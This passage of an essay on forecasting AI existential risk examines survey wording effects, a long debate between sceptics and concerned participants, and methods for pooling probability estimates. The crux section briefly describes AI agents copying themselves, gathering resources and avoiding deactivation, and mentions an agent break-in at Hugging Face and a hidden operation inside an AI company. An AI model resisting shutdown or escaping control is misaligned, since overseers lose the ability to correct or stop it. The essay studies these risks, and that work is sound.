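Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that Philip Tetlock's best-known study of political experts had no data directly testing whether forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile. It suggests that a fair long-range test would use things that change slowly, such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. A catastrophe caused by a new technology is not a slow change of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues cite later work in which experts beat simple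 base rates over 25 years on some types of question, although they were much less accurate than they were over two years.

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Predicting other people's predictions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score forecasts decades before anyone knows the outcome. Under "reciprocal scoring", organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another's median forecast. The teams learn within days how close they came. Because the teams are random, a forecaster's own careful answer should be the best guide to what the other team will conclude. On short-range questions, these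 scores correlate strongly with accuracy measured against actual outcomes.

The method cannot detect a mistake that both teams share. In 2022, two teams of superforecasters could have predicted each other's low odds of an AI winning olympiad gold almost perfectly, and both would still have been badly wrong about the result.

The first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published in November 2025, misstated what its experts had forecast. According to the report, the average expert thought there was a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description.

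In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is then

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%

Working backwards with the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a 23% vote believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

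Nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. The question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, contains the same change. Ezra Karger, who worked on both the panel and the reciprocal scoring proposal, defended asking about votes, arguing that researchers can count them in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but wanted the panel to answer the direct question as well.

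The error would change an estimate of catastrophe only modestly. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave AI a 1% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If all progress that isn't rapid counts as slow, the combined risk is 1.9% with a 23% chance of rapid progress and 1.2% with a 4% chance.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

A different change in wording had a much larger effect. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the 2022 tournament. The median respondent, answering in percentages, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%.

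In a follow-up, people from the same sample read ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for human extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%. Taken literally, it means respondents thought AI was a third as likely to cause human extinction as a random newborn was to become president.

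The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and critics disagree about which mattered. Some blame the format, because people usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where most values are between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in settings such as lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that a risk of "1 in 20" generally seems larger to people than "5%". Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. Others think the examples had more influence, because a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents suggests that odds of 1 in several million are normal answers.

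An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing the missing combinations of answer format and examples. One group would answer in percentages after reading that death by lightning has a probability of 0.0003%. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the people who saw rare events gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be the cause.

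Neither version of the survey is good evidence of people's real opinion. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but exaggerate its probability when asked to think about it. The percentage question could have caused that exaggeration, and the examples could have made the answers too low. Such a large difference between the two versions suggests that most respondents had no definite probability in mind.

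The follow-up did not include experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected them to be less affected, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Some forecasters can express tiny probabilities as percentages. One sceptic in the later study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote 0.0000001%. But even if the change of format and examples affected experts a thousand times less than it affected the public, it would still turn their 3% into about 1 in 20,000.

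Karger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that forecasters practise on simulated worlds to get better at judging probabilities below 1%. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work. Until such methods exist, researchers could at least ask survey respondents for the same probability in both formats and let them reconcile their answers.

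### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether longer discussion would bring the two sides together. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

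The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls, where paired opponents had to summarise each other's views. Sceptics also read arguments for taking the danger seriously and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to events outside the study. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

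Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since at the end each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had. Sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Concerned participants replied that humanity's survival depends on many things going right, and that nobody knows how to give a powerful system safe goals.

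The definition of catastrophe also kept the sceptics' figures low. It required extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. Even when the question was whether AI would kill over 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were far apart, at 1% and 32%.

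### How much a crux is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

Let C be the catastrophe and K the event in the crux. Participants gave their probabilities for C, for K, and for C if K happens. The researchers then calculated the probability of C if K does not happen:

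P(C | not K) = (P(C) − P(K) × P(C | K)) ÷ (1 − P(K))

The value of a crux to one person depends on how much each answer would change their forecast and how likely they think each answer is. A startling event has little value as a crux if the person is almost sure it won't happen. For two people, the researchers calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation while operating "in the wild". The table shows the pair for whom this crux had the median effect, using the study's pseudonyms.

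| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two forecasts of the crux into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a reduction of 5.35%.

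The expected narrowing of the gap between Yael and Blake comes entirely from the possibility that evaluators don't find the abilities, which would reassure Yael. If evaluators do find them, Yael would become much more worried, Blake would hardly change his mind, and the gap would widen by almost eight points. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

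Arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect any crux to raise their estimate. If their estimate is 0.1%, they cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The break-in at Hugging Face would not meet this crux on its own, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities, and much of the agents' activity stopped when their runs ended. Cotra expects a kind of hidden operation inside an AI company that would come closer to demonstrating the third ability, avoiding deactivation.

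Striking progress in AI need not change either side's estimate of the risk much. One proposed crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems. But the median concerned participant had put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved novel problems by 2030 and about 24% if it did not, while the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

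Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI able to transform the economy could also be dangerous, while others reasoned that in order to profit so much from AI, people must have learned to control it.

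By 2030, each side would learn most from whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers completely, so the answer to that question is expected to push the two groups further apart.

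These conditional forecasts are unreliable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI causes two deadly incidents by 2030, the later one killing more people. On a version of the question that allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some changed theirs substantially during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention.

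### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups had similar views on how capable AI will become this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that many important tasks might still need people, that AI's physical abilities would probably develop more slowly than its cognitive ones, and that powerful AI might not be widely deployed because of its cost or because society decided against it.

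Their totals were also close when the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

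The figures in the sceptics' column do not sum because each is a separate median. Their 7.6% for this century is more than 60 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Much of the original gap therefore depends on which outcomes count and when they happen, and a sceptic with a tiny P(doom) can still be substantially worried about lesser disasters.

The similar totals are weak evidence that either is right. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and two groups could arrive at 30% and 40% for different reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics generally trusted the slow pace of past change and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and often started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. The groups chose different reference classes, and eight weeks of discussion about AI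 did not settle that disagreement.

### Familiarity and concern

Some people who worry about AI think that others would share their concern if they knew the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* seems to support them. Of the 111 AI experts who replied, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

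Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. On this view, some experts give low estimates because they don't know the arguments, and the estimates of people who do know them deserve more weight.

Selection could produce the same pattern. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to study it and learn its vocabulary. This is a particular concern here because most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, so the respondents may also differ from AI experts in general.

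The safety researchers, for their part, were less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could argue that they worry because they know too little about how real systems work, and the survey would support that claim about as well as it supports the opposite one.

Experience outside the survey suggests that learning the arguments affects newcomers more than people who have already considered them. After Soares's Harvard talk, for example, many newcomers raised their estimates, but none of the self-described experts did. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already taken part in a tournament about existential risk, and another 80 hours of reading and debate raised their median estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

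## Combining estimates and stating what is not known

After eight weeks of debate, the sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed almost as much as when they began. Getting a single figure from people who disagree, or from conflicting threat models, requires a rule for combining their estimates, and the choice of rule can change the result severalfold.

### An invented example

Suppose two estimators, Ruth and Omar, consider the same threat models and agree on the risk of catastrophe under each: 40% if loss of control is the right account, 4% if misuse is, and 0.1% if AI is a normal technology. Both also see a 10% chance that the main route is one nobody has described, and neither will estimate the risk in that case. They disagree only about how likely each of the three accounts is to be right. Each contribution in the table is an account's weight (its probability of being right)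 multiplied by the risk under that account.

| Threat model | Risk if it is right | Ruth's weight | Ruth's contribution | Omar's weight | Omar's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40% | 25% | 10% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Misuse | 4% | 35% | 1.4% | 18% | 0.72% |
| AI as a normal technology | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Catch-all | Unknown | 10% | 0–10% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Total | – | 100% | 11.4–21.4% | 100% | 1.6–11.6% |

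Without the catch-all, Ruth's total is about seven times Omar's, and the whole difference comes from the weights. Better research on how a loss of control would unfold might halve the 40%. That would lower Ruth's total by five percentage points and Omar's by 0.4, but Ruth's would still be more than five times Omar's.

Both ranges are ten percentage points wide because the catch-all has a weight of 10% and its risk is unknown, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Ruth and Omar could agree on a total of 11.5%, but only if Ruth thinks the undescribed routes it covers are almost harmless and Omar thinks they are almost certain to end in catastrophe.

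Many estimators drop the catch-all and rescale the other weights to add up to 100%, which gives Ruth 12.7% and Omar 1.8%. This assumes that undescribed routes are as dangerous as the average described one. The 10% weight may also be too low, since the people who saw an incomplete fault tree for a car gave the missing branches far too little weight. If Ruth raised the catch-all to 30% and shrank her other weights in proportion, her range would be 8.9% to 38.9%.

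People can try this with their own figures in an online tree of threat pathways, which Herrington presents in *We made a map of the doom debate*. The tree comes from a 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users enter a probability for each pathway, see how sensitive their total is to each assumption and compare their views with other people's. Ruth and Omar can use such a tool to see where they disagree, but they still have to supply the weights themselves.

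### Two ways to average people

Pooling applies the same idea to people's answers. By the end of their debate, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The arithmetic mean of these is 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for his headline figure, is only 1.7%:

pooled odds = √(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.017

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are nearly the same when estimates are close together. For estimates of 20% and 40%, they are 30% and 29% respectively.

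The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that if one of two sources is right and nobody can tell which, the probability to act on is the arithmetic mean of the two. The same reasoning favoured the arithmetic mean for Bates's simulations. Ruth's calculation works in the same way, but with unequal weights.

The essay also shows that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. Suppose three experts agree that exactly one of three threat models is right. Each gives 50% to a different model and 25% to each of the others. The experts' answers are symmetrical, so the pooled probability of each model should be one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each model 32.5%, and the three add up to only 97%. An analyst could rescale them to 100%, but then the figure for one model would depend on whether anyone had asked about the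 other two.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that averaging probabilities can represent a group fairly but does not make the best use of the group's information. They favour geometric pooling for people who interpret the same information differently. With only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, geometric pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

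One reason to pool estimates using the geometric mean of the odds is that the result is the same whether the groups update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both groups learn something that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics move from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group from 20% to 43%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 4.9%, and so does applying the evidence directly to the old pooled figure of 1.7%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating before pooling gives 21.6%, while pooling before updating gives 25.1%. Someone who controls when the evidence comes out could therefore influence the group's answer. Dietrich and List use the term "external Bayesianity" for the property that prevents this.

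A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much a reader trusts each group. The sceptics considered this evidence less probable than the concerned group did, so the concerned group should get more weight. Bayes' rule raises its weight from 50% to 58%, and the weighted average of the updated figures is 25.1%, the same as pooling the estimates before updating.

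Geometric pooling is also more sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.17%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptics have strong grounds for their confidence, but otherwise a single careless answer can outweigh everyone else's. Pooling 20% with the 0.0000001% that one sceptic wrote gives about 1 in 63,000, and pooling it with zero gives zero.

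Commenters on the essay described two cases in which the same ten estimates should be combined differently. In one, ten people estimate the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket seem worth buying. In the other, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. A rule that uses only the numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The sceptics and the concerned group in effect disagree about which case AI risk resembles.

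Geometric pooling can also produce a total risk lower than any expert's estimate when the experts disagree about the mechanism. Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One attributes nine percentage points to loss of control and one to misuse, while the other does the reverse. The geometric mean for each route is √(9% × 1%), or 3%, and for no catastrophe it is 90%. These add up to 96%, and rescaling them to 100% leaves a total risk of 6.25%, although neither expert has offered a reason to think AI is safer. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) shows the same effect with two people who both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Geometric pooling raises the chance of no rain to 52%. An analyst can avoid this by pooling only the totals, but the result then depends on how finely the analyst divides the question.

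The geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the arithmetic mean on past forecasts. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved both scores by more than the gap between them. These were everyday questions, so the results are weak evidence about which way of averaging is better for a catastrophe that one group considers over 150 times as likely as another does.

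There is a reasonable argument for using either rule to combine the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates. The two groups had read much of the same material and debated it for weeks, which fits Dietrich and List's case for geometric pooling. But if they disagree mainly because they chose different reference classes, and one of those classes is roughly right, the arithmetic mean fits better. Hardly anyone in the study may have held a view close to the pooled figure, whether 1.7% or 10.1%, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell.

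### Counting the same evidence twice

The right combined estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the individual ones. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 1%, and each then finds evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. If their evidence is independent, applying both updates gives 22%. If they read the same paper, the combined estimate should stay at 5%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when each person's information is private.

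The right way to combine estimates also depends on what each expert believed before seeing their evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts with independent evidence who both end up at 25%. Combining their evidence gives 10% if both started at 50%, because the evidence lowered each estimate, but 50% if both started at 10%, because it raised them. Surveys of AI risk rarely record respondents' starting probabilities, so a reader usually can't make this calculation.

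Few estimates of AI risk are independent, because forecasters draw on the same published models and on one another's arguments. Someone who treats Carlsmith's estimate, the superforecasters' review of his premises and a language model's answer as separate confirmations may be counting one argument three times.

Averaging reduces the double-counting of shared evidence but does not remove it. Suppose four experts rely on the same published model and say 5%, while a fifth works independently and says 1%. The plain average is 4.2%. If the four contribute nothing beyond the model, they should count as one source, which makes the average 3%.

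People can also easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose Ruth enters the concerned group's 20% in her table as the risk if loss of control is the right account. She multiplies it by her weight of 25% for that account, which adds 5 percentage points to her total. But members of that group may have reached 20% by giving loss of control a 50% chance of being right and a 40% risk if it is. They have already allowed for the possibility that the account is wrong, so Ruth needs their 40% instead, which would add 10 points.

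Researchers could make it easier to see what an expert's estimate is based on by asking for their starting estimate, the sources that changed it, and the estimate they made before seeing anyone else's. Without those details, a reader can adopt the expert's overall figure or build one from base rates and models, but should not treat the two as independent evidence, because the expert may have used the same base rates and models.

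### Ranges instead of single figures

Ruth's 11.4–21.4% is an imprecise probability, which represents an opinion with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Elkin and Pettigrew explain the ends of such a range as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Ruth would buy at 11.4 cents or less, sell at 21.4 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

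A group can pool its opinions in the same way. If one member says 20% and another says 40%, the group reports 20–40%. For the sceptics and the concerned group, the range is 0.12–20%. The range always stays within the members' views, and it is the same whether the group pools before or after updating, while neither kind of average has both advantages. After evidence that triples the odds, the range becomes 0.36–43% in either order.

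The range can include every weighted average of the members' views or only the views themselves. The choice matters when a model has several paths to catastrophe. Suppose two experts agree that a misuse catastrophe and a loss-of-control catastrophe are independent. One gives each a 10% chance and the other gives each a 50% chance. Their average is 30% for each catastrophe and 13% for both happening, but independence would imply 9% for both. The average contains a correlation that neither expert believes in. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that keeping only the two original opinions avoids this. However, a reader who does not know which expert to trust may want the correlation, because one catastrophe would be evidence that the more pessimistic expert was right.

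A weakness of ranges is that one person can widen them almost without limit. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert with poorly supported views whose extreme figure leaves the group with a range as wide as 1–99%. Published estimates of AI risk already run from effectively zero to 99%, so a range that includes everyone excludes almost nothing. Narrowing it means deciding whose opinion to leave out, and Elkin and Pettigrew know of no settled way to do that.

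A very wide range can also be impossible to narrow with evidence. Ruth and Omar allow the risk from undescribed routes to be anything between 0% and 100%. Evidence that triples the odds would raise an estimate of 1% to about 3% and an estimate of 50% to 75%, but the range would still stretch from 0% to 100%.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes another way to show how much is unknown. The brief, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

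Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if they all do. The support for a star, 1/6, is called its belief. Subtracting the support against a star, 2/6, from 1 gives its plausibility, 4/6. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

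For AI risk, Lohn divides an opinion into three parts that add up to 1: support for catastrophe (C), support for no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

The theory allows for evidence that supports one side without supporting the other. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives 80% support to his guilt, but the other 20% does not support his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her testimony provides no information.

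An expert's ordinary probability can hide large differences of this kind. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C ÷ (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which list belief, disbelief and uncertainty, both give a probability of 25%. Someone who reports the first claims to have all the relevant evidence, and plausibility (belief plus uncertainty) is also 25%, while someone who reports the second knows almost nothing, and plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which triplet it came from.

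Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group, who estimated 0.1% and 25% before their debate. The sceptics could hold the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Belief in catastrophe, the first number in each, would then be 0.05% for both groups. They would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is, and so about how much remains unknown.

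Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the groups probably also differed on belief, because the concerned group had a positive argument for catastrophe and the sceptics had one against it.

### Two experts, several answers

Lohn then combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on how the remaining 85% and 80% are assigned. If both remainders represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If both count against catastrophe, they are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

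Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. A product counts as support for catastrophe if both parts support it, or if one supports it and the other is ignorance. If the rest of each expert's triplet is assigned to ignorance, these products add up to 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. Belief therefore rises to 32%, and plausibility is 100% because neither expert has evidence against catastrophe.

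If each expert's remaining probability is counted against catastrophe, the product of their probabilities is 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other opposes it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, so the belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 4.2%. A rule by the computer scientist Ronald Yager treats the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

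Lohn also considers an analyst who counts the remainders against catastrophe but trusts each expert only 30%. The analyst multiplies the first two parts of each triplet by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance. If the experts have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results.

| What the experts' remainders mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
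|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with 30% trust | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, with 30% trust | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, with 30% trust | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, although the experts' certainty in catastrophe never changed. Most of that variation comes from how the analyst interprets the remainders. Asking the experts for full triplets would settle the interpretation, but the analyst would still have to choose a combination rule. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts are independent, so they would count shared evidence twice. If both experts had learned everything from one paper, for example, their combined belief should not rise to 32%.

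Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in whatever order an analyst combines the experts' estimates, as Lohn says, but only if the analyst adjusts the weights. If the analyst pools two experts' estimates equally and then pools the result equally with a third expert's, the third expert gets half the total weight, just as with ordinary averages.

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described the best-known one, using two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. In a version with threat models, one expert is 99% certain that the main danger is loss of control, another is 99% certain that it is misuse, and both give the remaining 1% to organisational accidents. They overlap only on accidents, with a product of 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict, so the combined result is certainty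 that the main danger is accidents, which both experts had nearly ruled out. Yager's rule assigns the conflicting 99.99% to ignorance, a much more sensible result for experts who disagree so completely.

### Turning ignorance into a probability

Lohn's formula for converting a triplet into a probability leaves out the ignorance term, I, which is equivalent to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 25%, based on 0.4% of the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. When an expert has no evidence against catastrophe, as in [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives 100%, while an even split gives 57.5%.

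With the same triplets, an even split would also raise the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to 25% and the concerned group's from 25% to 50%, so the groups would differ by a factor of two instead of 250.

The same choice arises in the invented example. Ruth's table is equivalent to the triplet [0.114, 0.786, 0.1], so her belief is 11.4% and her plausibility is 21.4%. Lohn's formula gives 12.7%, the same as she gets by dropping the catch-all and rescaling. An even split gives 16.4%. For Omar, Lohn's formula gives 1.8% and an even split gives 6.6%.

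Estimates of belief and plausibility are no better founded than ordinary probabilities. Lohn concedes that they also "attempt to quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities. They could be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim, as it can be with witnesses. But Lohn's main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

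Triplets would also be harder to test than single probabilities. Researchers can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It is less clear what record would count against a forecaster who reports a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, especially since Lohn warns that the two numbers are not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

A Bayesian can object that a single credence can already represent ignorance. With the die, she would ask what is likely to be on the unseen sides. If each has a one in three chance of being a star, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. If each has an even chance, it is 5/12, or about 42%. Lohn's formula and the even split give these same two answers, but the Bayesian has to state and defend her assumption about the unseen sides.

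She would add that people need a single figure to act. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk of catastrophe is above 5%. Omar cannot decide whether to take it from his range of 1.6–11.6% alone. Although he can refuse bets priced within his range, he has to choose here, because doing nothing is also a choice. Some decision rules use the whole range, but each requires a further assumption about which part matters most.

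A single credence leaves out how easily new evidence would change it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. After ten heads in a row, the first person still says 50%, while the second, using Laplace's rule, says 92%. A Bayesian can convey this difference by saying how much particular evidence would change her credence, as participants did when they forecast the effects of each crux. Lohn objects that fuller descriptions, such as a probability distribution over possible risks, usually impose a shape that nobody can justify.

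Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These questions are useful even to someone who rejects his combination rules. To answer them, Omar would have to explain why he gives the normal-technology view a weight of 70%, and Ruth would have to explain why she gives loss of control 25%. Both would have to admit that they have no evidence either way about the risk from undescribed routes to catastrophe.

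## Whether the numbers are good enough to guide policy

Lohn would keep probabilities in policy discussions and ask what evidence they are based on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities at all. They object to using the forecasts to justify laws that other people have to obey, but not to forecasting AI catastrophe as research or to companies using such forecasts privately.

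### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to convince a sceptic of an estimate. An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases, a deductive one follows from a reliable model, and a subjective one rests on the forecaster's judgment. Astronomers can combine the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI forecasters have neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable model of technological progress and governance, so they are left with subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

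Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare risks, because someone who exaggerates those risks could have one too. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores that the first forecaster is better.

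The other half of the argument is political. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, the files that let anyone run and modify them, would hurt companies and researchers who build on those models. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government owes these people a justification, because it should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, a probability estimate that the forecaster cannot explain does not provide that justification. Because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

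### Three replies

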